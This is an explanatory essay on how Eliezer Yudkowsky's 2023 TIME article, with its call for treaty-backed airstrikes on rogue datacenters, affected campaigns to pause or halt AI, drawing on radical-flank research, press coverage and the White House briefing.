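# How talk of military enforcement has affected the campaign to halt or pause AI

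## What the 2023 TIME article asked governments to do

Since 2023 a loose movement of researchers, campaign groups and policy organisations has asked governments to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Its members fear that companies will build machines more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them. Some want a pause, meaning a stop or slowdown that ends after a set time or once developers meet stated conditions. Others want a halt, meaning an indefinite, worldwide stop to training the most capable systems. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a new AI model. Anyone who proposes a halt has to say what the participating states would do if another state kept training these systems.

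In March 2023, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Since 2001 he has worked on alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI want what people want, and TIME says many regard him as a founder of that field. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That sentence presented a mass-market readership with the idea of military enforcement, meaning the use or threat of armed force by states to stop AI development that a halt forbids. People have disagreed ever since about whether it made a halt easier to discuss or made those who want one easier to dismiss. Much of that disagreement concerns things he did not propose.

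### The letter and the reply

Yudkowsky was answering an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out in March and called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and cover every key actor, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon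 Musk.

The Future of Life Institute asked for nothing that would require military force. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Institute answered the concern about foreign rivals by saying that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. That answer would fail for a thirty-year pause, because a country that ignored the pause would have ample time to overtake those that observed it.

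The Institute dates its letter 22 March, a week before Yudkowsky's article of 29 March. But Yudkowsky refers to a letter "published today", and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he and others signed. The Institute says someone shared the embargoed text on social media too early, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

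Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing and said that he respected everyone who signed the letter. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was one of them. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In his view, the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions is that everyone on Earth dies. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He also thought there would be no chance to try again, because a failed first attempt would kill everyone.

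Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down large clusters of GPUs (the specialised chips companies use to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for a training run, lowering the cap as training methods become more efficient. If the United States went first, he wrote, it would have to convince China that it was not seeking an advantage. He said he might exempt narrow systems that work on biology and never learn from internet text, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

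### The enforcement passage

The article's proposal about force is in two sentences. The one about airstrikes applies if intelligence services report that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster". The target is therefore a state that has not joined the agreement. Construction alone is enough to trigger a response, without evidence that a training run has begun or that a dangerous system exists. Yudkowsky gives no minimum size for the cluster, though the surrounding sentences deal with large ones, and two days later he described the target as a data center "that might kill everyone on Earth".

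Yudkowsky then wrote that governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing" to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He was asking for readiness to act under an agreement that did not exist in 2023, and he did not name any data center to be bombed that year.

The passage is written entirely in imperatives, so it does not say who would send the aircraft. The next paragraph names the actors. It says diplomats should state openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that "allied nuclear countries" will run some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

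Yudkowsky did not say who would check the intelligence, and he mentioned no warning, negotiation or sanctions between the discovery of a cluster and its destruction. The passage is so short that it could fairly be read as assuming those steps, which would make it something like the policy states already follow on nuclear proliferation, with a very harsh last resort, or as a call to send bombers on the strength of an intelligence report. How alarming newcomers find it probably depends a good deal on which reading they choose.

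### Four readings

Readers have taken the passage as a call for private violence against AI companies, first use of nuclear weapons, enforcement of a treaty against states that signed it, or preventive strikes on states that did not sign. A person could support one of these proposals and strongly oppose the others.

The article gives the least support to private violence. Every instruction in it concerns something only governments can do, such as making treaties, tracking chip sales or running an air force. Within a day, however, people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and he replied on Twitter on 30 March. He argued that people ordinarily use "violence" to mean unlawful force, so someone can oppose violence without opposing taxation or objecting to hitting a mugger who attacks first. He gave the example of a city councillor who enforces restrictive rules on house-building. Yudkowsky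 thinks such rules are wrong and that force ultimately backs them, as it does any law. But he argued that a person who shot the councillor would harm society, and would misuse the language by pleading that the councillor had been violent too.

He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he allowed that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. In a short TED talk later that spring, he rejected violence by individuals more plainly, telling his host that he had never proposed it and that the decisive argument against it was that it would not work. His Twitter posts had instead appealed to the value of law. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguished lawful from unlawful force by its predictability, since people can foresee lawful force and so avoid it.

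The article gave more basis for thinking that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons for enforcement. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, for instance, said he wanted the world to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they continued the research. Yudkowsky rejected this on 31 March. He said he would accept the risk that a country might start a nuclear exchange in retaliation for a conventional strike on its data center. He still supported the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons and saw no reason to use them on a data center when conventional bombs would do.

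His account is consistent with the article's text, since the only attack it mentions is an airstrike and its only nuclear language concerns risk and priorities. His claim that any reader would find this obvious is less convincing. To make the point on Twitter, he had to add in square brackets that the other country would initiate the nuclear exchange, and the article has no such phrase. The article also ranks preventing AI extinction above preventing full nuclear war, and a hurried reader could easily conclude from this that he would start one.

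Enforcement against signatories is the most familiar of the four ideas, and the airstrike sentence does not mention it. Yudkowsky plainly expected members to have to keep their word. He wrote on 30 March that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. But governments that join a treaty have at least consented to its terms, unlike those that stay out. Yudkowsky accepted critics' point that most international agreements, including those against nuclear proliferation, bind only the states that sign them.

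Yudkowsky meant preventive strikes on countries that had not signed the agreement. He confirmed this on 31 March in stronger terms than the article's, saying that signatories should be prepared to destroy the data center even if its owner is a nuclear power that threatens to respond with nuclear weapons. He called this policy "extraordinary" and offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Without that strike, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait.

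The comparison with Osirak is loose. Israel did destroy the reactor before Iraq could finish it, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and Israel acted alone. Iraq was also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel had never joined, so the strike did not enforce an agreement on an outsider. His distinction between lawful and unlawful force is also of limited help. An alliance does not have the kind of legal authority over a country that declined to join it that a city council has over the city's residents, and calling a strike on that country "enforcement" assumes some such authority.

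Yudkowsky could not drop the threat of strikes from his plan. He wrote that if every country had to sign voluntarily, the halt would be impossible rather than just extraordinary. A coalition that is ready to strike outsiders can protect itself even if Russia, his example, refuses to take part. A worldwide halt without strikes would therefore need some other way to deal with countries that refuse to join, such as trade pressure or control over the supply of chips.

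### Why he said it openly

The first of Yudkowsky's two reasons for spelling the policy out was honesty towards the public. He took from George Orwell the idea that euphemisms win support for brutal policies by hiding the harm those policies do, and from the science-fiction novelist Robert Heinlein the idea that citizens should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who bear arms for them. He said he had been explicit about force partly so that honest opponents could argue that his treaty did not justify it. He resented people who, in his view, punished him for his candour.

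The other reason is deterrence. Suppose Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large training run could kill their populations, while Russia believes a nuclear threat will make them back down. Russia goes ahead with the run, the allies bomb the site, and a war follows that a clearer warning might have prevented. Yudkowsky thought both world wars began through a similar lack of clarity. The argument depends only on what the allies believe and would do, not on whether AI is dangerous.

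Neither reason was a prediction that the airstrike sentence would persuade people. Yudkowsky did think policymakers would accept so large a demand only if they understood that their own children would otherwise die, but that view of persuasion concerns the danger and has little to do with airstrikes. He also wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. Even if he was right, on his own premises, to be frank, his frankness could still have damaged the cause.

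### What would count as help or harm

Two ideas from the study of politics and social movements describe effects the sentence might have had. The Overton window is the range of policies that public figures can support without being dismissed as extreme. The range shifts over time, and legislators who step outside it damage their reputations. The radical flank effect is the increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its most extreme members. In March 2023, Yudkowsky was the radical flank, and the moderates were the people asking for a six-month pause. The Overton window can shift without a change in support for the moderates, and vice versa.

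Talk of military enforcement can affect three separate outcomes, so whether it helped has no single answer. The first is support for a halt, meaning how many people, and which people, want governments to stop the training of the most capable systems. The second is acceptance of military enforcement, which can grow where support for a halt does not. A defence planner may want the option of bombing a rival's data centers so that his own country can win the AI race, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted. The third is the standing of those who want a halt, meaning whether officials, journalists and other researchers will meet them, quote them and take them seriously. A campaigner could lose standing over the talk of airstrikes even as public support for the treaty grew.

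The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers give one random group the case for a halt with the airstrike sentence and another group the same case without it, then compare the groups' support for a halt and their opinion of the advocate. Officials seldom take part in experiments, so the nearest substitute for them is testimony or a document, such as a legislator's statement that the article first brought her to the subject, or a record of a ministry giving the airstrikes as its reason for turning campaigners away. Opponents' repeated use of the quotation shows that they found it useful, but it harmed the campaign only if people who might have listened stopped listening because of it.

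Polls from before and after March 2023 are much weaker evidence. GPT-4, the pause letter and the TIME article all came out within about two weeks, and the rapid progress of AI since then has given people other reasons to want a halt. People who later made similar proposals may have reached them independently. Yudkowsky also predicted in the article that everyone on Earth would die, demanded an indefinite stop and ranked AI above nuclear war, and any of these could have put readers off. The right comparison is with the same article, published the same week, without the airstrike passage.

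## How an extreme demand can help or hurt its own side

In 1975 the American feminist writer Jo Freeman used the term "radical flank" for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable. Sociologists and psychologists have since studied whether such groups help the rest of a movement or discredit it, with mixed results. Most of their evidence concerns protest tactics such as blocking roads and damaging property, whereas Yudkowsky published a demand in a magazine. The research applies to him only if audiences react to radical demands roughly as they react to radical behaviour.

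### How it could help

People judge how extreme a proposal is partly by comparing it with others they know. Someone who read only the pause letter in March 2023 might have thought a six-month stop drastic. If she then read that governments should be ready to bomb data centers, the pause would have seemed more moderate. She might then have seen the letter's signers as sensible people like herself and supported them more. This effect, called contrast, works only if the reader sees both demands, understands that different people made them, and is undecided enough to change her mind.

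Contrast with Yudkowsky's position should help campaigners for a pause more than campaigners for a halt, because he also wants a halt. Campaigners for a halt look mild beside him only if their audience treats enforcement by airstrike as a separate demand that they don't make.

An extreme demand can also draw news coverage to a subject that editors would otherwise ignore. Chloe Kovacheff, who studies reactions to protest, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that dramatic or sensational events attract more coverage and so make more people aware of a movement. Some of those people might look into the danger from AI and end up supporting a milder demand. But the coverage has to include the reason for the extreme one. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm et al., 2024) cites research by Omar Wasow on protest in the United States, in which public discussion moved from civil rights to "social control"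 when protesters turned violent. The equivalent for AI would be a news story that discusses whether Yudkowsky wants a nuclear war but never explains why he is afraid of AI.

Third, he may have made it easier for others to speak. Suppose an official privately thinks a halt is necessary but does not want to be the first in her ministry to say so. If somebody outside the ministry has said something much stronger and people still take him seriously, she risks less by calling for a halt, and her colleagues then risk less by agreeing with her. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes a related process that the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a belief more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them express it, and still more people hear it. Lichtenberg points out that this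 can happen whether the belief is true or false.

His example is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to build superhuman AI. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, and three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed his account. This suggests that colleagues will speak up once one person has, but it is poor evidence about the effect of calling for airstrikes. Coxon's post spread because of a warning, and Lichtenberg attributes much of its reach to a public that had already turned against data centers.

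An extreme demand can also help its side by showing candour. Anyone who thinks about a worldwide halt will soon wonder what happens to countries that refuse, and may distrust a campaigner who avoids the question. An advocate who admits that the policy could mean war harms his own reputation, and his willingness to do so is some evidence that he believes what he says about the danger. But a sincere advocate can still have poor judgment, and a reader could easily decide that Yudkowsky is both honest and frightening. The main experiments on radical flanks measured how radical a group seemed and how much people identified with it and supported it, but not how honest they thought it was, so the results don't show how large this benefit might be.

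### How it could hurt

An extreme demand can also hurt moderates by association, which works against any benefit they get from contrast. For example, a reader might hear talk of airstrikes and remember them as something that people worried about AI want. When she meets a campaigner for a six-month pause months later, she assumes he wants airstrikes too and trusts him less, so he loses her support even though he never mentioned force. Psychologists use the term assimilation for cases where an audience's impression of one group carries over to another.

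The association between a halt and airstrikes rests on an argument as well as a vague memory. A critic can cite Yudkowsky's view that a purely voluntary halt is impossible, and say that anyone who wants a halt must eventually accept airstrikes, whether or not she mentions them. A campaigner for a short pause can more easily say that the question of airstrikes does not arise.

Opponents who would rather not argue about whether advanced AI is dangerous can also quote the airstrike sentence and argue about that instead. They do not have to distort it, since it is alarming as written. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, warn that leaders of an opposing movement may deliberately tie moderates to their radical flank. The researchers expect this to reduce any support moderates gain from the contrast with radicals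 and, in extreme cases, to cause a net loss of support.

Some people in ministries, universities or AI companies who favour a halt might also stop saying so, to protect their careers, if the word now makes their colleagues think of bombers. The audience would then hear fewer moderate voices and a larger proportion of extreme ones, and be more likely to associate the two. This is the reverse of the official's situation, and whether others speak up or fall silent probably depends on what they see happen to the person who spoke first. A public poll cannot detect this silence, so the evidence would have to come from the people who kept quiet.

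### What happened in other movements

Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the phrase "radical flank effect", studied donations to the American civil rights movement. In 1984 he reported that moderate organisations had received more money as black militants became prominent, much of it from white donors. This contradicted a common belief that the militants had provoked a white backlash that hurt the moderates. In a later book with income figures from 1952 to 1970, he reported that the moderates' income from outside sources began a general rise in 1957. According to a review in Southern Changes, 46 percent of that outside income is estimated or missing.

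Even complete financial accounts would leave the cause in doubt, because donors in the 1960s had many reasons to give to civil rights groups apart from a fear of militants. Simpson and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell cause from effect in observational studies of this kind, because a faction may turn radical when it sees a moderate rival winning public support. Still, Haines studied actual donations, which most later researchers have not done.

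Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments to test cause and effect. They recruited 1,116 Americans for one on animal rights and 1,656 for the other on climate through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly gave the first group either moderate or radical tactics and either a moderate or a radical agenda. The second group was always the same moderate one, and participants then said how much they supported and identified with it.

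In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic, throwing animal blood and entrails on streets and meat trucks and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers and meat producers. In the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Radical tactics by one group raised average support for the other, moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical when the other group used radical tactics, as contrast predicts. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

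Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made it easier for participants to contrast the moderates with the radicals. Participants read about both groups within minutes, so they had no time to mix them up in memory, and nobody told them that the two were really the same. A further analysis of the climate data also found some tendency to hold the radicals' tactics against the moderates, but other effects outweighed it.

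Dasch and colleagues ran a similar pair of experiments with invented newspaper articles. In the first, 485 people in Britain read about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group was violent than when both were peaceful, a much larger gain than in the American experiments. The second experiment had 455 American participants and concerned a campaign against fracking. There the peaceful group gained only 0.16 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Participants who already sympathised with the cause did support the peaceful group more when it appeared beside a violent one, but support among the others hardly changed. If the same is true of AI, contrast would mostly strengthen support among people who are already worried.

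These two experiments also cast some doubt on the usual explanation, that a peaceful group seems milder by contrast with a violent one. British participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside the violent one, and American participants rated it no differently. Yet support for the peaceful group rose in Britain. People may have supported it to distance themselves from the violent group, without thinking it any milder.

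Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most.

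An international climate conference, COP27, took place during the same weeks and may have caused some of the change. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies generally, as one would expect if the protests had their own effect. That is a reasonable point, but the effect is small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or roughly a third. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have encouraged people to contrast them.

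The protests did not measurably increase support for climate policies. Support rose between the two surveys, but Social Change Lab puts this down largely to COP27. It tended to rise slightly less among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more, though that difference could be chance. Social Change Lab also saw signs of polarisation. As people heard more about Just Stop Oil, those already cool towards Friends of the Earth became less favourable to climate policies, while those who liked Friends of the Earth became more favourable. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall awareness, but weak when they looked at changes over the fortnight.

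The largest of the experiments, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no gain in support for a more moderate climate group. Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens and tested reactions to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who learned of the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the protest, the larger these losses were.

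That agrees with earlier American work on whether extreme protest reduces support for a movement's cause. In six experiments for *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described protests to participants recruited through Mechanical Turk. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, and the extreme protests included vandalism and blocked highways. In all six, participants supported the movement less when its protests were more extreme. In five, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their politics. The researchers concluded that participants thought the extreme protests immoral, so they felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

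But extreme tactics do not always reduce support for the cause. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme climate protests left people more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, than moderate protests did. Support fell only for the activists who used the disruptive tactics. Nylund, one of the researchers, said this differed from earlier findings about other movements and suggested that the public may distinguish unusually clearly between climate activists and climate action.

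It is hard to say why the French and the 2025 results differ so much on the same issue, since the protests, samples and questions all varied. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, still calls the effectiveness of radical climate tactics uncertain, which seems right. The most common finding is that people who behave radically lose support themselves. The evidence that moderates gain is mixed, and the gains researchers have measured have usually been small.

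### Radical demands without radical tactics

Yudkowsky made a radical demand and used no radical tactic, and Simpson and colleagues tested that combination. In the animal rights experiment, the group with a radical agenda wanted people to stop eating animals and using animal products altogether, while its moderate counterpart wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating. In the climate experiment, the radical agenda was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over fifteen. Average support for the separate moderate group was as follows:

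| The other group's agenda and tactics | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

The third row is the closest to Yudkowsky's case. In both experiments, support for the moderates was slightly higher than in the first row, but differences that small could easily be chance. Across all participants, a radical agenda had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The only sign of a benefit was in the animal rights experiment, where people identified more with the moderates when the other group had a radical agenda. This did not happen in the climate experiment.

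Simpson and colleagues conclude that a radical group's tactics affect support for moderates but its agenda does not. They suspect that the public trusts what a group does more than what it writes about itself. But neither of their experiments alone clearly shows that tactics affect this support more than agendas do. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the effect of a radical agenda in the climate experiment could be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about three, which would be close to the gain from radical tactics. The experiments do make it unlikely that a radical agenda has a large effect in either direction, at least when nobody is trying to connect the moderates with the radicals.

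The group that made the radical demand lost much of its support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it had a radical agenda. When it used radical tactics, support fell about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99. In the climate experiment, a radical agenda also sharply reduced support for the group that held it. If this carries over to AI, the airstrike sentence did the most damage to Yudkowsky's reputation, and perhaps to MIRI's.

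Other evidence suggests that radical demands can help their own side. In six survey experiments on American policy questions, adding an extreme policy to the debate made mainstream policies on the same side look more centrist, and support for those policies rose. These experiments tested policies rather than protests, so they are a better match for the TIME article. Respondents' own views did not seem to change, but they saw the range of options differently, so a moderate policy looked closer to what they already wanted. In that sense, an extreme proposal can widen the range of acceptable policies without persuading anyone that the proposal itself is right. But TIME readers came across the airstrikes in an article by a named man who also predicted the death of everyone on Earth, rather than as one option among several, and a demand is easier to hold against a movement when a spokesman is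 attached to it.

Some readers may also have taken the sentence as support for a violent tactic, private attacks on AI companies. They would have seen Yudkowsky as similar to the animal rights activists in Simpson and colleagues' experiment, who advocated violence against farmers. The findings suggest that this misreading could have made the people asking for a pause look better while damaging Yudkowsky's own standing. This evidence is weak, because the activists in the experiment also blocked traffic and threw entrails at trucks, and it is unclear how much of the effect came from their words.

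In an earlier working paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, Feinberg's team did count "inflammatory rhetoric" as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. Such tactics lowered support for the cause in three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Inflammatory rhetoric at a protest differs from an argument about treaties, but the team's explanation could apply to both. If people turn away from protesters because the protest seems immoral, they might turn away from a writer because bombing another country seems immoral. But protesters who block a road inconvenience people now, whereas Yudkowsky proposed that governments, whose use of force most people accept, should be ready to use it under a treaty that did not yet exist.

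The working paper gives reason to doubt campaigners' own sense of what works. Self-identified activists said they were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support, but the team found that such tactics reduced support among the public.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how contrast and association can add up to a gain or a loss. Let c be the gain in support for the moderates that comes from contrast, averaged over the whole audience. Let p be the share of the audience that ascribes the extreme demand to the moderates, and let a be the loss of support, in points, among that share. Then:

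net change for moderates = c − p × a

Suppose the moderates gain 4 points from the contrast with a demand for airstrikes (c), but lose 20 points among people who think they want airstrikes too (a). If 10 percent of the audience thinks this, the moderates lose 2 points on average from the association and finish 2 points up. At 20 percent, the gain and the loss cancel. At 30 percent, they lose 6 points and finish 2 points down. The same demand can therefore help or hurt the moderates, depending on how many people attribute it to them.

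These numbers are made up, though 4 points is close to the gain from radical tactics in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured the net change, not c alone. The finding on radical agendas is hard to interpret for the same reason. A net effect near zero could mean that a radical demand produces neither contrast nor association, or that it produces both and they cancel. The difference matters for AI because if a demand produces no contrast (c is zero), the moderates lose as soon as anyone confuses them with the person who made it. If a is still 20 points and 10 percent of the audience confuses them, they would lose 2 points.

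The numbers will also vary by audience. A member of the public who vaguely remembers talk of airstrikes may never learn that the pause letter did not mention them. An official can ask a visiting campaigner about them directly, which should lower p. But an official who dislikes the answer may refuse to meet that organisation again, so a could be much larger.

Timing also matters. The pause letter and the TIME article came out within about a week of each other, so interested readers could compare them, which favors contrast. Simpson and colleagues suspect that association becomes more likely when people hear about the two groups further apart in time. For example, someone might have first come across the airstrike sentence in 2023 and met a pause campaigner two years later.

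Of the three quantities, p is the easiest for either side to change after publication. Opponents raise it by persuading people that everyone who wants to slow AI down wants airstrikes, and campaigners lower it by convincing people that they themselves do not. Simpson and colleagues' experiments included neither kind of persuasion.

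## How the article was received and turned against its author's camp

Journalists and critics began shortening Yudkowsky's passage on enforcement within days. He had proposed an airstrike only if governments had reached an agreement and intelligence reported a GPU cluster in a country outside it. They tended to mention only the airstrike, which made it easier to attribute the demand to anyone who worried about AI.

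### From treaty enforcement to "bomb data centers"

The technology news site Futurism ran the headline *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI*, which is preserved in a repost by the Lifeboat Foundation. The headline left out the treaty and the word "rogue", so someone who saw only that could suppose that Yudkowsky wanted to bomb the data centers of 2023, including American ones. Futurism's writer also described him as wanting to "militantly put an end to" AI and to shut it down "by any means necessary", and neither phrase is his. But the writer then quoted both of his sentences about force accurately, including the reference to a country outside the agreement, and ended by suggesting that his view might be worth hearing.

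Vice also quoted the passage in full. Its headline, in which Yudkowsky finds nuclear war "preferable to developing advanced AI", is closer to his text than the story's claim that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. But he had compared nuclear war with extinction, not with developing AI. He thinks developing advanced AI leads to extinction, but most readers in 2023 did not, so to them he would have seemed to prefer nuclear war to an ordinary advance in technology.

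Vice went on to treat the United States and China as the countries most likely to bomb each other, and imagined a Chinese strike on a data center in San Antonio. Yudkowsky wanted both countries in the agreement, but his passage exempts no country, so a Chinese data center would have been a target if China had refused to join. Vice's writer also objected, without misreading him, that nuclear weapons exist and extinction by AI is a hypothesis. He thought the systems of 2023 were nowhere near posing that danger and cared more about scams and wrongful arrests. With those views, he would probably have rejected a halt whatever Yudkowsky said about enforcing it.

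Other outlets emphasized different things. The headline of AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* keeps the important adjective "rogue". Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don't Wear Fedoras* (2023), a long primer, has the subtitle "Should we bomb the GPU clusters?" and a picture of a bomber dropping hats. The Daily Hodl's *Everyone on Earth Will Die Unless Major AI Changes Are Implemented* (2023) leads with extinction.

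The short version of the article stayed in use after the article was no longer news. When Futurism later covered a Bloomberg interview in which Yudkowsky said he expected everyone to die, it introduced him as a provocateur who had "called for bombing machine learning data centers", so readers learned that about him before they reached his argument. This fits Simpson and colleagues' finding that people with a radical agenda lose a good deal of support because of it, though nobody measured the effect on support for Yudkowsky.

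The step from bombing to "violence" is clearest in a newsletter by Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires. *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, published in early April, reduced the article to three demands, the last being to bomb any country that tries to build new GPU clusters, even a nuclear power. This summary leaves out the agreement but is otherwise roughly what Yudkowsky meant. Solana then referred to "calls for real-world violence" and ended by warning, "You're going to get someone killed."

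He did not claim that Yudkowsky wanted private attacks. He compared Yudkowsky to people who call abortion murder but don't act as if they believe it, and doubted that Yudkowsky would ever take up arms against nearby engineers. He worried that some unstable reader would. After the attacks of 2026, writers at The Dossier and Tech Policy Press raised a similar worry about apocalyptic talk.

Of the people quoted in the early coverage, Solana comes closest to someone the passage drove away. He agreed that building something nobody understands is dangerous, and he wanted more openness from AI companies. But he had heard Yudkowsky's predictions years before and didn't believe them, and he dismissed the article's account of how an AI might kill people as "magic". He also complained that most technology leaders had not objected to the talk of force. If he was right, the airstrike sentence did Yudkowsky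 less harm among those leaders in the first week than one might have guessed.

### The White House briefing of 30 March

People often cite the laughter at a White House press briefing the day after the article came out as proof that the article damaged the cause. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that the room laughed at the prediction of extinction and at the way a reporter put it, and that nobody mentioned airstrikes.

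Most of the briefing was about other matters, mainly Russia's arrest of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. Late in the session, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as a thousand very smart people wanted. Jean-Pierre took him to mean the pause letter. She answered soberly, and the transcript records no laughter at this point. She talked about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and a "comprehensive process" under way.

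Doocy then cited an expert from MIRI who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". People laughed for the first time, as did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. He said that it sounded crazy and asked whether it was, and she referred again to the comprehensive process. He then asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. She replied that the administration took the subject very seriously, and people laughed again when she said Doocy had described the risks "in a very dramatic way". He asked whether anything was more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying. After more laughter, she thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter apologised for turning to "a little more serious topic", Gershkovich.

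The transcriber could not hear a few of Doocy's words in his question about the pause letter and just before he repeats the line about everyone dying. Given where the gaps fall, he probably did not mention airstrikes in either. Fox News also left out the airstrikes in its story on its reporter's exchange, although it quoted the article at some length, including the demand for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. The press secretary referred Fox to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

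The briefing is therefore no evidence about the airstrike sentence. It does suggest that the article would have met with some ridicule without that sentence, since the extinction claim was enough to make the room laugh, though the laughter may have been at Doocy's deadpan understatement. Jean-Pierre gave her respectful answer about the pause letter before Doocy mentioned Yudkowsky, so a contrast with his wilder demand cannot explain it.

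TIME's profile of Yudkowsky for its 2023 list of influential people in AI mentioned the briefing as a sign of the article's reach. It also noted his TED talk and his appearance that year on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman. These invitations suggest that the article did not make Yudkowsky an outcast, but they don't show how officials treated people who asked for something milder.

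### Disagreement among people who shared his fears

Many readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, and of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum already thought that AI might cause human extinction. Somebody posted a link to the TIME article on the EA Forum that same evening, and readers voted it up to a score of 212. Commenters on both sites argued about the passage on force almost at once.

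Some on LessWrong welcomed the article because it stated the demand in full. One reader had noticed the Overton window moving over the previous few weeks and hoped that Yudkowsky would open the way to further steps. This reader also thought Yudkowsky had answered a suspicion common among programmers, that the pause letter was a ploy by companies losing the race. His candour helped here, because someone who accepts the risk of war to stop everyone is plainly not after six months' commercial advantage. The article can't be credited with starting the shift in the Overton window, though, since by the reader's own account that had begun before it appeared.

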